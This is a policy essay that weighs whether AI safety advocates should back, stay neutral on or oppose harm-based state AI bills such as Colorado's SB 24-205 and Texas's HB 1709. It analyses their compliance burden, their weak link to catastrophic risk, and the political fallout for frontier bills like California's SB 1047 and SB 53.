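# Whether AI safety advocates should distance themselves from burdensome harm-based AI bills

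## Two kinds of AI bill and the groups behind them

American state legislatures have considered two kinds of artificial intelligence (AI) bill. A harm-based bill regulates uses of AI to prevent present harms, above all discrimination in decisions about individuals. A frontier bill aims to reduce catastrophic risk by placing duties on the developers of the most capable AI models. Catastrophic risk means the risk of mass death, very large damage or loss of human control caused by or through AI.

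Safety advocates, meaning people and organisations whose main policy aim is to reduce catastrophic risk, draft and lobby for frontier bills. Harm-based bills mostly come from other people, but the same legislators consider both kinds, often in the same session. When a large harm-based bill comes up, safety advocates must decide whether to endorse it, stay neutral or oppose it.

### What a harm-based bill requires

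Harm-based bills regulate the use of AI in consequential decisions, which affect a person's access to things like work, housing, credit, insurance, education or health care. They divide the duties between a developer, which builds or substantially modifies an AI system, and a deployer, which uses it in its own business or agency. Suppose a hospital buys software to rank applicants for nursing jobs. The software company, as developer, must give the hospital documentation of the system and of any known or reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination. The hospital, as deployer, must run a risk management programme and complete an impact assessment, a written analysis of the system's purpose, risks and safeguards. It must also tell applicants that software is a substantial factor in the decision, and let those it rejects correct false data and appeal, to a person where feasible. These duties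 follow the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the first broad state statute of this kind.

Other states copied the pattern. Rogers (2025) surveyed that year's bills for the tracking service BillTrack50 and found the term "algorithmic discrimination" in 24 of them, impact assessments in 21 and risk management provisions in 18. The bills differ mainly in who must comply and who may sue. Colorado exempted businesses with fewer than 50 employees, while a Hawaii bill exempted only those with fewer than 25. Most bills left enforcement to the state attorney general, but those in Illinois, New York and Vermont would have let individuals sue.

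Algorithmic discrimination is unlawful different treatment of, or unequal effect on, a protected group that results from the use of an automated system. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) uses the phrase "differential treatment or impact". The word "impact" brings in the legal standard of disparate impact, under which unequal results can count as discrimination without proof of intent. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains that this standard is attractive because an algorithm's results can be counted, while looking for its intent is futile. In 2015, for example, Amazon discovered that a résumé-screening algorithm it had built but not used marked down women, which could have happened without anyone intending it.

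In employment law, an applicant makes a disparate impact claim by showing that a practice disadvantages a protected group. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary to the business, but can still lose for having refused a less discriminatory alternative that would have served the business equally well. The chapter finds this standard weaker than its popularity with legislators suggests, because employers can often tie an algorithm to a business need, and because Supreme Court decisions since 2009 have put the constitutionality of disparate impact rules in doubt. Yet of the 75 state and federal bills it surveys, from January 2022 to September 2024, more relied on testing or auditing a system's results than on any other method. The other methods were banning a use outright, restricting the data a system may take in, and requiring procedures such as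 notice and human review.

Colorado's act never took effect in its original form. In May 2026 the legislature replaced it with a narrower one. The new act keeps notice, data correction and human review but drops risk programmes, impact assessments and bias audits, according to National Law Review's *Rocky Mountain Rewrite* (2026).

### Where the harm-based bills came from

The ideas behind these bills predate ChatGPT, according to a history that Dean Ball, a policy analyst and critic of the bills, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in February 2025. He writes that from about 2015 to 2022, academics, journalists and activists worried mainly about bias: facial recognition that led to false arrests, policing software that sent officers disproportionately to black and Hispanic neighbourhoods, and a hospital system that recommended less care for black patients because less had been spent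 on their care in the past. The Biden administration addressed the concern in documents such as its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. New York City passed a law on automated hiring tools in 2021, but advocates soon judged it too narrow because an employer could avoid it by having someone glance at the software's recommendation. That experience helps explain why later state bills cover software that plays a substantial part in a decision, even if it doesn't make the decision alone.

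The paperwork requirements come from a different source, privacy law. European privacy law and the state privacy laws that followed it had created a profession of compliance staff who wrote risk plans and data protection assessments. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, applied the same tools to "high-risk" uses, and the American bills resemble it closely. The Act exempts a system that performs "a narrow procedural task" or improves the result of a completed human activity. Ball compares this with Virginia's 2025 bill, which has the same exemptions in nearly the same words, and he is plainly right that the American bills borrowed from the Act. He also notes where the American drafts went further than Europe, above all in making developers liable for negligence.

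Ball's more contested claim concerns the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank that gets over 90% of its money from the private sector. The Forum convened the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, which has a steering committee led by the Connecticut senator James Maroney. By October 2024, the group had grown to more than 200 lawmakers from over 45 states (Future of Privacy Forum, 2024). Ball thinks the Forum's role was in many ways to help export European technology regulation to American statehouses. He observes that nearly every legislator on the steering committee introduced a bill on algorithmic discrimination, and that the bills often share wording. He also notes that Forum staff wrote broadly supportive op-eds and that legislators publicly thanked the staff. He does not say who led the drafting or claim that the companies funding the Forum wanted the bills.

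The Future of Privacy Forum denies the charge. Its chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, wrote on 25 February 2025 that the Forum does not work to import European-style regulation, that lawmakers drove the group's agenda, and that the Forum served as a "neutral facilitator". He added that it had played no part in the Texas bill, whose Republican author, Giovanni Capriglione, had worked with the conservative Texas Public Policy Foundation. In the same post, he withdrew the Forum from the group to protect the Forum's reputation for neutrality.

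In a late 2024 open letter, IAPP's *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*, about sixty legislators wrote that they had worked together since 2022 and planned to release draft model bills by January. That collaboration can explain the bills' shared wording without a hidden author. Calling the Future of Privacy Forum "neutral" may still be generous, since the Forum wrote in its own report that it "directly engaged with state policymakers on numerous proposals". The bills most likely came from a coordinated effort by legislators, with expert help from the Forum. Nothing on the public record shows that the Forum wrote them.

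The group continued after the Forum left. By May 2025, according to Privacy Daily's *Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium* (2025), its members were preparing a letter against a proposal in Congress to halt enforcement of state AI laws for ten years. The moratorium would have been a form of preemption, a federal rule that overrides or blocks state laws on the same matter, and it threatened frontier laws as much as harm-based ones.

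### What a frontier bill requires

A frontier bill applies only to models or developers above a set size, measured by training computation, spending or revenue, so it covers few companies. Those companies must typically publish a safety protocol explaining how they test for and guard against catastrophic harm, report serious incidents to the state, and allow employees to warn the authorities. The hospital that uses applicant-ranking software has no duties under such a bill, even if the software runs on a covered model.

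The best-known example is California state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 of 2024. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the bill would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train to write a safety and security protocol, be able to shut a model down fully, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a mass-casualty weapon or a devastating cyberattack. Developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor each year, report safety incidents to the attorney general, who could sue them, and not retaliate against whistleblowers. The bill would have created a state Board of Frontier Models and begun planning for CalCompute, a public computing cluster.

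SB 53, a narrower California bill that became law in September 2025, kept the protocol, incident reports and whistleblower protection but left out the audits and shutdown requirement.

Frontier bills grew out of a movement rooted in philosophy and computer science. Its members think highly capable AI could escape human control or help small groups obtain weapons of mass destruction. Few state legislators had heard much about these concerns before May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

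A year later, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), opened with a letter from current and former employees of frontier AI companies. They listed dangers ranging from the entrenchment of existing inequalities to human extinction. Some people who worry about one end of that range also care about the other, but the two groups have separate organisations and separate bills.

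### The organisations

Consumer and digital-rights groups do much of the public work on harm-based bills. Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Leads Coalition Urging Inclusion of Labor, Civil Rights, and Consumer Protection* (2025), about a campaign in Maryland, lists many of the groups that regularly take part: the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the Center for Democracy & Technology, Consumer Reports, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and TechEquity Action. Civil-rights organisations and labour unions also join them. The unions take part because employers use the software these bills cover on union members.

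None of these groups can be relied on to support the bill a legislature is considering. Consumer Reports welcomed Colorado's 2024 act as a step in the right direction. The Colorado AFL-CIO, a federation of unions, opposed it because the act relied on companies to report their own discrimination. Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Testifies on State AI Legislation Model to Multistate Group of Lawmakers* criticises overbroad exemptions and calls for a private right of action, which would let individuals sue. A safety group that endorses a harm-based bill to please its allies may therefore find some of them testifying against the bill.

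Business was divided too, though less evenly. Bedayn, Haigh and colleagues (2024), in *First state attempts to regulate AI have mile-wide self-reporting loopholes*, report that the industry offered tentative support while fighting the accountability measures. The Consumer Technology Association bought advertisements against Connecticut's bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed California's. Workday, which sells hiring software, endorsed the California bill once legislators had removed citizens' right to sue. Even Colorado's reduced act of 2026 has not satisfied the national business lobby. In October, Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules, or failing that, a grace period or staged dates.

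The safety advocates who back frontier bills include the Center for AI Safety, through its lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology. The opponents of frontier bills only partly overlap with the opponents of harm-based bills. Gluck (2024) reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* that much of Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, opposed SB 1047.

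Some organisations and legislators belong to both camps. Encode, a youth-led group, began in 2020 as Encode Justice with a campaign against a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic risk scores, and it later took up catastrophic risk. Economic Security Project Action comes from the movement for guaranteed income and against concentrated corporate power. Both co-sponsored SB 1047 with the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. (In California an outside group can "sponsor" a bill by helping to draft the text and campaigning for it.) Among legislators, Alex Bores signed the multistate letter and later sponsored New York's RAISE Act, a frontier bill. Encode, unlike the Center for AI Safety, would have to disown its own origins to distance itself from harm-based bills.

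### The stances

A group endorses a bill when it asks legislators to pass it, whether in a letter, in testimony or by joining the bill's coalition. It opposes a bill when it asks them to vote no. Neutrality ranges from silence to a public statement that the group takes no position. The difference can matter because opponents may still count a silent group among the bill's supporters, while a group that publicly says it had no part in the bill puts some distance between itself and the bill without opposing it.

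Lobbyists also use conditional positions. "Support if amended" promises an endorsement in return for named changes, and "oppose unless amended" names the changes that would end the group's opposition. A group can change its position as the bill changes, as Workday did in California. None of these labels shows a group's motive. The Colorado AFL-CIO can oppose a bill because it finds the duties too weak, while a chamber of commerce opposes the same bill because it finds them too heavy. A safety group that opposes a harm-based bill therefore has to explain which opponents it agrees with.

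The case for distance is that a frontier bill can lose support when people link its backers, fairly or not, to an unpopular harm-based bill. A legislator who has heard for a year from small businesses angry about impact assessments may not distinguish these from a safety protocol for a few large developers. The case against is that distance could alienate useful allies, since consumer, labour and civil-rights groups may decline to campaign for a frontier bill if its backers disowned their harm-based bill. Public argument over the choice began with the veto of SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected to a threshold based on cost and computation, and warned that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained, in the language of harm-based bills, that the bill took no account of whether a system handles sensitive data, operates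 in "high-risk environments" or takes part in "critical decision-making". He had vetoed the country's most prominent frontier bill partly because it was not more like a harm-based bill, so safety advocates had to ask whether to help write the law he seemed to prefer or warn against it.

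## How to judge a bill's burden and its effect on catastrophic risk

Before a safety group takes a position on a bill, it needs to know how much work the bill creates for the people it covers and whether the bill makes a catastrophe less likely. Colorado's SB 24-205 is a good bill to practise on, because drafters elsewhere used the same pattern and Colorado's later rewrite shows which parts its legislature was willing to give up.

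### Who and what the bill covers

Suppose a Colorado landscaping firm with 30 employees advertises for an office manager and gets 200 applications. The owner pastes the résumés into a general-purpose chatbot, asks it to rank them, and interviews the top ten.

The act Colorado passed in 2024 covers any AI system that makes a consequential decision or is a "substantial factor" in one. A substantial factor is AI output that assists in the decision and is capable of altering the outcome. This includes any prediction, recommendation or other content about a person that someone uses as a basis for the decision. The ranking of applicants qualifies even though the owner chooses whom to hire and might have picked the same ten people unaided, because the output only has to be capable of changing the result.

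The act also lists technologies that it doesn't treat as high-risk, including calculators, spreadsheets, spell-checkers and chatbots whose usage policy forbids discriminatory content. But a listed technology loses this protection if it becomes a substantial factor in a consequential decision. A separate exclusion, for "a narrow procedural task", would probably protect the owner if she had only asked the chatbot to sort the résumés by date.

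Ball considers almost the same case in Hyperdimensional. He asks whether filtering résumés with ChatGPT would count and answers "Maybe!" For a ranking, the text supports a plain yes. In his other example, an employer advertises a job on a social media platform whose algorithms show the ad mainly to white and Asian men. The text doesn't settle whether the employer then owes an impact assessment for the platform's advertising system. In January 2025, after months of meetings, Colorado's task force reported "firm disagreement" over how to define a substantial factor.

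Some organisations fall partly or wholly outside the act. Insurers that follow Colorado's existing rules on algorithms count as compliant, and so do banks whose regulators impose equivalent requirements. Work under a Department of Defense contract is exempt unless the system helps decide who gets a job or a home. Anyone who claims an exemption has to prove that they qualify.

### What the employer and the chatbot company must do

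Developers and deployers must use "reasonable care" to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. If they meet the act's other requirements, the law presumes they used reasonable care, and the attorney general has to show otherwise.

A deployer with 50 or more employees has many other duties. It must run a risk management programme that is reasonable in light of a recognised standard, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It must complete an impact assessment every year, and another within 90 days of any substantial modification to the system. The assessment covers the system's purpose, risks, safeguards, data and performance, and how the deployer monitors it. The deployer must also keep these records for three years after it stops using the system, check yearly that the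 system isn't discriminating, and describe its systems on its website.

With fewer than 50 employees, the landscaping firm can avoid the programme, the assessment, the yearly check and the website statement, but only if it also meets three conditions. It must not train the system on its own data, it must pass on to applicants any suitable impact assessment that the developer has supplied, and it must use the system only for the purposes that the developer disclosed to it. The firm could fail the last condition, because the company behind a general-purpose chatbot may never have listed résumé screening as an intended use. In that case, the firm appears to lose the exemption and have to complete the same paperwork as a large employer.

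Small businesses are exempt from only part of the act, so a legislator's promise that they are exempt is incomplete. Even with the exemption, the firm must tell all 200 applicants, before it decides, that it is using AI, what it is using it for, and how to contact the firm. After it hires someone, it must give each of the other 199 a statement of the main reasons for the rejection, how and how much the AI contributed, and what data the system processed and where the data came from. Each of them may then use the rights of correction and appeal. If the firm discovers that the chatbot has discriminated, it has 90 days to tell the attorney general.

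The developer's main job is to give the deployer enough information to do all this. It documents the system's intended and harmful uses, the type of training data, the known limitations, how it tested for discrimination, and how a person should monitor the system. It must also warn the attorney general and its customers within 90 days of learning that the system has probably discriminated. It may withhold trade secrets. An employer that alters a system in a way that creates a new, foreseeable risk of discrimination becomes a developer too, but it needn't write the developer's documents unless it supplies the system to someone else.

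Only the attorney general can enforce the act. A company has a defence if it found and fixed the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and otherwise follows the NIST framework or an equivalent. A rejected applicant cannot sue under the act, but she keeps any claims she has under existing discrimination law. Neither the defence nor the act's presumption of reasonable care applies to those claims.

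### What compliance would cost

SB 24-205 never took effect, so no one could measure its cost. In Hyperdimensional, Ball cites the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, for the claim that the EU AI Act could add as much as 17% to "any corporate spending on AI", though 5 to 15% is more typical. He treats this as a rough estimate for the American bills and thinks the spread of general-purpose chatbots could push the cost higher.

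According to DataGuidance's *EU* (2021), the 17% comes from a study by CEPS and two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone, which the European Commission published on 21 April 2021. The study therefore estimated the cost of the first proposal for the Act, not the law the EU eventually adopted. Mueller soon announced bigger numbers in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, which presented a report by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act. The report also predicted that AI investment would fall by almost a fifth, and that a small or mid-sized company using a high-risk system could pay up to €400,000. CEPS addressed the Center's figures that September in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021). The Commission's own analysis also had critics, including Haataja and Bryson in *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?*.

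Ball applies the 17% too widely. As he explains, the Act's expensive duties fall on high-risk systems, so a surcharge for those duties can't apply to all of a company's AI spending. A retailer that uses AI to write advertisements and forecast demand would pay little of it. A company that already tests and documents its software would also have lower extra costs. The 5 to 15% figure is even less reliable. The same range circulated in 2021 as the Commission's estimate of the share of AI systems that would count as high-risk, so it may not be a cost estimate at all. Safety advocates who oppose a bill shouldn't repeat either number as the price of an American law.

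A percentage of AI spending is also the wrong measure of the burden on a small deployer. If the landscaping firm pays $30 a month for its chatbot, 17% comes to about $61 a year. But if each of its 199 rejection statements takes ten minutes, the firm spends about 33 hours on a single vacancy. Template letters would cut that sharply, but the time would still depend on the number of applicants, not the price of the software. The European figure is probably too high for the whole economy but too low for the kind of business that complains to its legislator.

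Better numbers may not be available soon. Crenshaw complained in October 2026 that Colorado's Department of Law had published no quantitative analysis of what its rules for the replacement act would cost businesses.

New York City's Local Law 144, which is already in force, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and they found published audits from 18 and notices from 13. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because the law covers only tools that largely replace human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. Enforcement has also been weak. In late 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found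 one problem, while state auditors who looked at the same companies found at least 17 possible violations.

Local Law 144 seems to have imposed little cost on most employers and given most applicants little information. Colorado's broader definition made its law harder to avoid, which raised both the possible benefit and the possible cost. A safety group should estimate a bill's burden both as written and as the state is likely to enforce it. The second estimate is closer to the real economic cost, but the first may matter more politically because businesses and their lawyers object to the duties in the text before anyone knows how strictly the state will enforce them.

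### What the duties are meant to achieve

Defenders of these bills argue that existing discrimination law acts too late. It lets an applicant sue after she has lost the job, and only if she suspects discrimination. A rejected applicant usually gets a form email. If she doesn't know that software ranked her, she can't question the ranking, correct an error in it, or find the other people it treated the same way. Telling applicants about the software and giving them a statement of reasons solves that problem. Impact assessments are supposed to make the employer look for discrimination before anyone gets hurt.

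Ball accepts in Hyperdimensional that some of the research on algorithmic bias is "quite damning", but he thinks the laws would achieve too little for their cost. He writes that testing often catches biased systems before release, and that civil-rights and consumer law can deal with the rest. He points to facial recognition, where a Washington Post survey of police departments found eight false arrests, with charges dropped in every case. That example has little bearing on Colorado's act, which doesn't list arrests among its consequential decisions. His point about existing law is stronger, but those laws help only people who know they have something to complain about.

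The two parts of the defenders' case support different duties. If the problem is that people don't know they were judged by a machine, a notice and a right to human review mostly solve it at modest cost. The case for yearly impact assessments depends on whether employers who write them find and fix discrimination, and Colorado's law was never in force long enough to show that. A safety group that accepts only the first part can endorse the notice and review provisions and ask the legislature to drop the rest.

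### Whether rules on use reduce catastrophic risk

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues that rules on how people use AI miss catastrophic risk because the danger lies in the model. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon has that ability whether a hospital uses it to rank nurses or a student uses it to write essays. Someone who wants to build the weapon won't comply with a rule that requires an impact assessment. And if a model might escape its developer's control, the time to act is during training and testing, before any employer has bought it.

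The text of SB 24-205 supports him. Its duties concern systems that help decide about jobs, loans, housing and the like, and the risk that companies must look for is discrimination. A developer that discovered its model could plan a cyberattack would not have to report this under the act. The act also states that it doesn't restrict research, testing or development before a system reaches the market, apart from tests in real-world conditions. That pre-market stage is one of the most important for a frontier bill to cover.

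The best reply is that practices developed under a discrimination bill can carry over to catastrophic risk. SB 24-205 would have made developers document what their systems can and can't do, including known harmful uses, and report one kind of harm to the state by a deadline. It would also have rewarded adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Companies that had built these habits for discrimination might find it easier to extend them to more dangerous capabilities. The attorney general's staff would also have learned to read technical documents and question AI companies, skills a state needs to enforce a frontier law.

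Herbosch defends something close to this in *Beyond the False Dichotomy*. He argues that narrow procedural duties, such as robust documentation and clear accountability, could equip regulators for both present and future AI without hindering innovation much. He is a law professor at KU Leuven and a scholar at the Institute for Law & AI, so he knows both debates. But he uses "AI safety" to mean safeguards against AI risks in general, and he bases his argument on liability and discrimination law. He doesn't show that documents written for hiring software would help anyone notice a model that could cause mass casualties. He also doesn't favour comprehensive harm-based bills, and he criticises the EU AI Act, which the American drafters imitated, as sweeping and poorly aimed.

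A bill's budget is one way to check the claim about state expertise. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which replaced the 2024 act, gives the Department of Law $46,190 in its first year for consumer protection, antitrust and civil rights, assuming the work needs four-tenths of one full-time position. Someone in that job will learn a good deal about hiring software, but that is little preparation for overseeing a frontier developer.

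The replacement also drops the requirement that developers report to the attorney general and the defence that rewarded adversarial testing. These features most resembled a frontier bill, so the carry-over argument is weaker for Colorado's current law than for the original.

Mondaq's *Colorado’s Proposed ADMT Rules* (2026) contrasts Colorado's approach with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six frontier companies signed in September 2026. The Accord calls for internal controls on model safety, dedicated safety teams, board oversight and outside evaluation. Unlike Colorado's law, it isn't enforceable, but it does address the systems that could cause a catastrophe.

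A harm-based bill of this kind therefore probably reduces catastrophic risk very little, and any benefit is indirect. Safety advocates can still support one because it makes hiring fairer or because they value the people who want it, but they shouldn't claim that it protects the public from catastrophe. This assessment could change if another section of the bill covered the most capable models regardless of use, so it is worth reading the whole bill before deciding.

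### How Colorado replaced its act

When Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed SB 24-205 in May 2024, he urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to Workforce Bulletin's *Colorado’s Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI*. The legislature first moved the starting date from February to June 2026, then replaced the act with SB 26-189. Legislators introduced the new bill on 1 May 2026, both chambers had passed it by 9 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

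The speed is misleading because the bargaining had taken years. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes negotiations between groups that wanted stronger consumer protection and groups that feared the cost, with technology companies warning that firms would avoid Colorado. Senator Robert Rodriguez sponsored both the original act and its replacement.

The new act regulates "automated decision-making technology", which includes older software as well as AI. The table compares the main duties.

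| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duties | AI output that assists a decision and could alter it | Output that is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome |
| Duty of care | Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | None |
| Developer's documents | Uses, training data, limitations, discrimination testing, data governance | Uses, categories of training data, known limitations, instructions for use and human review |
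| Deployer's internal work | Risk programme, yearly impact assessment, yearly check for discrimination | Records that show compliance, kept for three years |
| Small employers | Conditional exemption from the internal work below 50 employees | No exemption |
| Notice before the decision | Directly to the person where possible | A prominent public notice or link is enough |
| After an adverse decision | Main reasons, the AI's contribution, type and source of data | Within 30 days, a description of the decision, the tool's role and the person's rights |
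| Correction and review | Data correction, and an appeal to a person if technically feasible | Data correction, and review by a trained person if commercially reasonable |
| Discovered discrimination | Report to the attorney general within 90 days | No report |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only, with a defence for companies that find and fix violations | Attorney general only, usually with 60 days to fix a violation (until 2030) |
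| Contracts | No rule on shifting liability | Contracts can't shift liability for a company's own discrimination |
| Starting date | February 2026, then June 2026; never took effect | 1 January 2027 |

The landscaping firm is better off under the new act, even though the size exemption is gone, because the act also removed most of the duties the exemption covered. The firm still has to post a notice, write to the 199 people it rejects, review decisions on request and keep records. It could avoid most of this by asking the chatbot only to summarise the résumés, since the act excludes tools used solely for summaries, a gap similar to New York's. The firm also bears more of the legal risk. A developer isn't liable for discrimination that results from a use it didn't intend, market or contract for, so an employer that ranks applicants with a chatbot not meant for that purpose may be solely liable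 for the result.

Lawyers disagree about how much the legislature took out. Mondaq (2026) argues that the new act is far from deregulation, since it removes the exemptions for banks and may apply at a lower threshold than "substantial factor" did. It is right about the banks, and that change is important. Its claim about the threshold rests more on the names of the two tests than on their definitions. The 2024 act covered output that was capable of altering a decision, while the new one requires that the output affect it. The exemption for health-care organisations appears broader in the new act, though Mondaq describes it as narrower. The 2024 act exempted organisations covered by the federal health privacy law only for certain recommendations that weren't high-risk. The new one exempts them from most duties, except in employment decisions.

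The act's implementing rules could restore some of the burden. The attorney general published a first draft in August 2026, with two possible standards for when a tool matters enough to trigger the duties. Both included a presumption against the employer. Under the lower standard, the law would presume that the tool influenced the decision if its output concerned the applicant, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the result agreed with it, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Seeks Input on Proposed AI Regs Ahead of Rulemaking Hearing* (2026). An employer could rebut this by showing that the decision-maker had recorded an independent judgement before seeing the output. The landscaping firm's owner couldn't show this, having read the ranking first. The draft also required rejection notices to give specific reasons, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules For Its AI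 And Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026), although the new statute mentions only the decision and the tool's role. Someone who judged SB 26-189 by its text alone would therefore have underestimated the work it could require of employers.

The attorney general revised the draft on 6 October after more than sixty comments, and Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) notes that this version wasn't final either. At the time of the hearing on 26 October, business groups still wanted more time, as Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported. The attorney general had offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but Crenshaw objected that this promise wouldn't be binding. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay asked for stronger rules, according to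 EPIC. The act requires the attorney general to adopt the rules by 1 January 2027, the day companies must start to comply.

A lawsuit could still delay that date. The AI company xAI sued over the 2024 act in April 2026, and enforcement is suspended for now, according to Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026). But the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), expected the new act to start on time unless the suit delayed it, and in October Mondaq still described enforcement as subject to the case. As of the October hearing, the case was pending in the federal district court in Colorado.

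## How to estimate the damage from being associated with an unpopular bill

Colorado's legislators spent two years backing away from the AI act they passed in 2024, and bills with similar duties have drawn opposition in other states. A safety group with a frontier AI bill before the same legislators needs to estimate the damage from association, meaning the support its own bill will lose because of that opposition.

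The group should count only the damage it can avoid by keeping its distance. Suppose a frontier bill needs 21 votes in a 40-seat state senate and has 19. Six more senators like the idea but are angry about a separate bill that would make employers write impact assessments. Four of them are so tired of the subject that they will vote against any AI bill. The other two will vote for the frontier bill unless its backers endorse the impact assessment bill. Endorsing it would therefore lose two votes, and the frontier bill would fail. The other four votes are lost whatever the group does, so it shouldn't count them.

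Association with an unpopular bill could do damage in four ways. Opponents may describe the harm-based bill and the frontier bill as one. Federal politicians may attack harm-based laws in terms broad enough to cover frontier laws too. Legislators may tire of AI bills of any kind. The frontier bill's backers may lose their reputation for asking for little. A group needs to know which of these is happening, because it can do a lot to protect its own reputation but very little about the wording of a federal statute.

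### Opponents who describe the bills as one thing

If opponents were successfully conflating frontier bills with harm-based ones, they would attack a frontier bill for duties it doesn't contain, such as bias testing, and legislators would repeat the attack in hearings. A comparison of the two isn't enough evidence of this, because it may be accurate or even favor the frontier bill.

Texas is the best place to look. Representative Giovanni Capriglione introduced HB 1709, the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, just before Christmas 2024, three months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The bill followed the pattern of Colorado's act but also banned some uses of AI outright, such as social scoring, and set fines of up to $200,000 per violation (Meyer 2025, *Texas legislature to consider tough AI bill*).

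Ball thought HB 1709 was much harsher than SB 1047. In an essay that the Foundation for American Innovation republished, he called it "the most aggressive AI regulation America has seen" with a serious chance of passing. He found a duty of "reasonable care" in both bills, but SB 1047 limited it to the most expensive models and to harms above $500 million, while HB 1709 applied it to models of any size or cost. He also thought HB 1709 clashed with the priorities of the Republican Party, which had just won an election partly on deregulation.

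Reason Foundation's *Proposed artificial intelligence legislation would drive innovation out of Texas* made a looser and more partisan comparison. The libertarian think tank suggested that HB 1709 might be attracting Texas Democrats because it resembled SB 1047 and the EU AI Act, which Democrats liked, but named no provision that the Texas and California bills shared. Meyer, by contrast, explained in Fortune that HB 1709 was largely about discrimination and SB 1047 about catastrophic risk. He also quoted Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with funding from technology companies, who objected to broad state AI rules in general and wanted any such rules to be federal.

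Some opposition to HB 1709, a Texas AI bill with a Republican sponsor, was cultural. A news item on the R Street Institute's website is headlined *Consumer group finds flaws in ‘woke’ Texas AI bill*, although the institute's analyst Adam Thierer argues in it that discrimination is already illegal under Texas and federal law. The label fitted the bill poorly, because the bill would also have covered discrimination against people's political views, a common conservative complaint about technology companies (Ackie, Flores and colleagues, 2025, *Texas Joins the Fray and Enacts AI Legislation*). If a Republican sponsor and a clause on political viewpoints couldn't prevent the label, a safety group's press release is unlikely to control what opponents call a bill.

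In Texas, critics of the harm-based bill HB 1709 compared it to SB 1047, a more famous frontier bill, so the reputational damage ran in an unexpected direction. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who largely supported HB 1709 and wanted it tougher, had as much reason to want distance from safety advocates as they had to want it from him.

HB 1709 died in committee. Capriglione replaced it with HB 149, which Governor Greg Abbott signed on 22 June 2025. The new act prohibits developing or deploying an AI system with intent to discriminate unlawfully. Under the act, disparate impact doesn't prove intent. Most of its duties fall on government bodies, and private employers don't have to tell applicants that they use AI. Ackie and colleagues report that opponents of HB 1709 objected to its bureaucracy, its penalties, its effect on small developers, and its possible conflict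 with the First Amendment. The Texas case shows that a burdensome harm-based bill can fail even with a Republican sponsor, but not that such a bill causes a frontier bill to fail too.

The White House provided a clearer case of merging separate laws in November 2025, when it circulated a draft executive order against state AI laws. *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that the draft attributed recent laws in California and Colorado to "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy". Regulatory capture means that companies shape regulation to suit themselves. The two laws had different authors and purposes, and nothing suggests that one strategy produced them both.

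Even here, the administration had a separate complaint about each law. The draft text in *Rumored Trump EO* describes California's SB 53 as a burdensome reporting law that rests on a "purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophic risk, and Colorado's law as one that pushes developers to build diversity politics into their models. Someone who thinks catastrophic risk is imaginary would dislike SB 53 even if Colorado had never passed anything. A safety group that had publicly opposed Colorado's act could have answered the charge of a common strategy, but would still have faced the complaint that SB 53 rests on speculation.

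### Preemption that sweeps in frontier laws

Federal politicians who complain about harm-based laws could accidentally override frontier laws too, by writing a rule broad enough to cover both. If politicians objected to the frontier laws themselves, their rule would name duties such as safety protocols and incident reports, and might leave harm-based laws alone. The federal record contains examples of both patterns.

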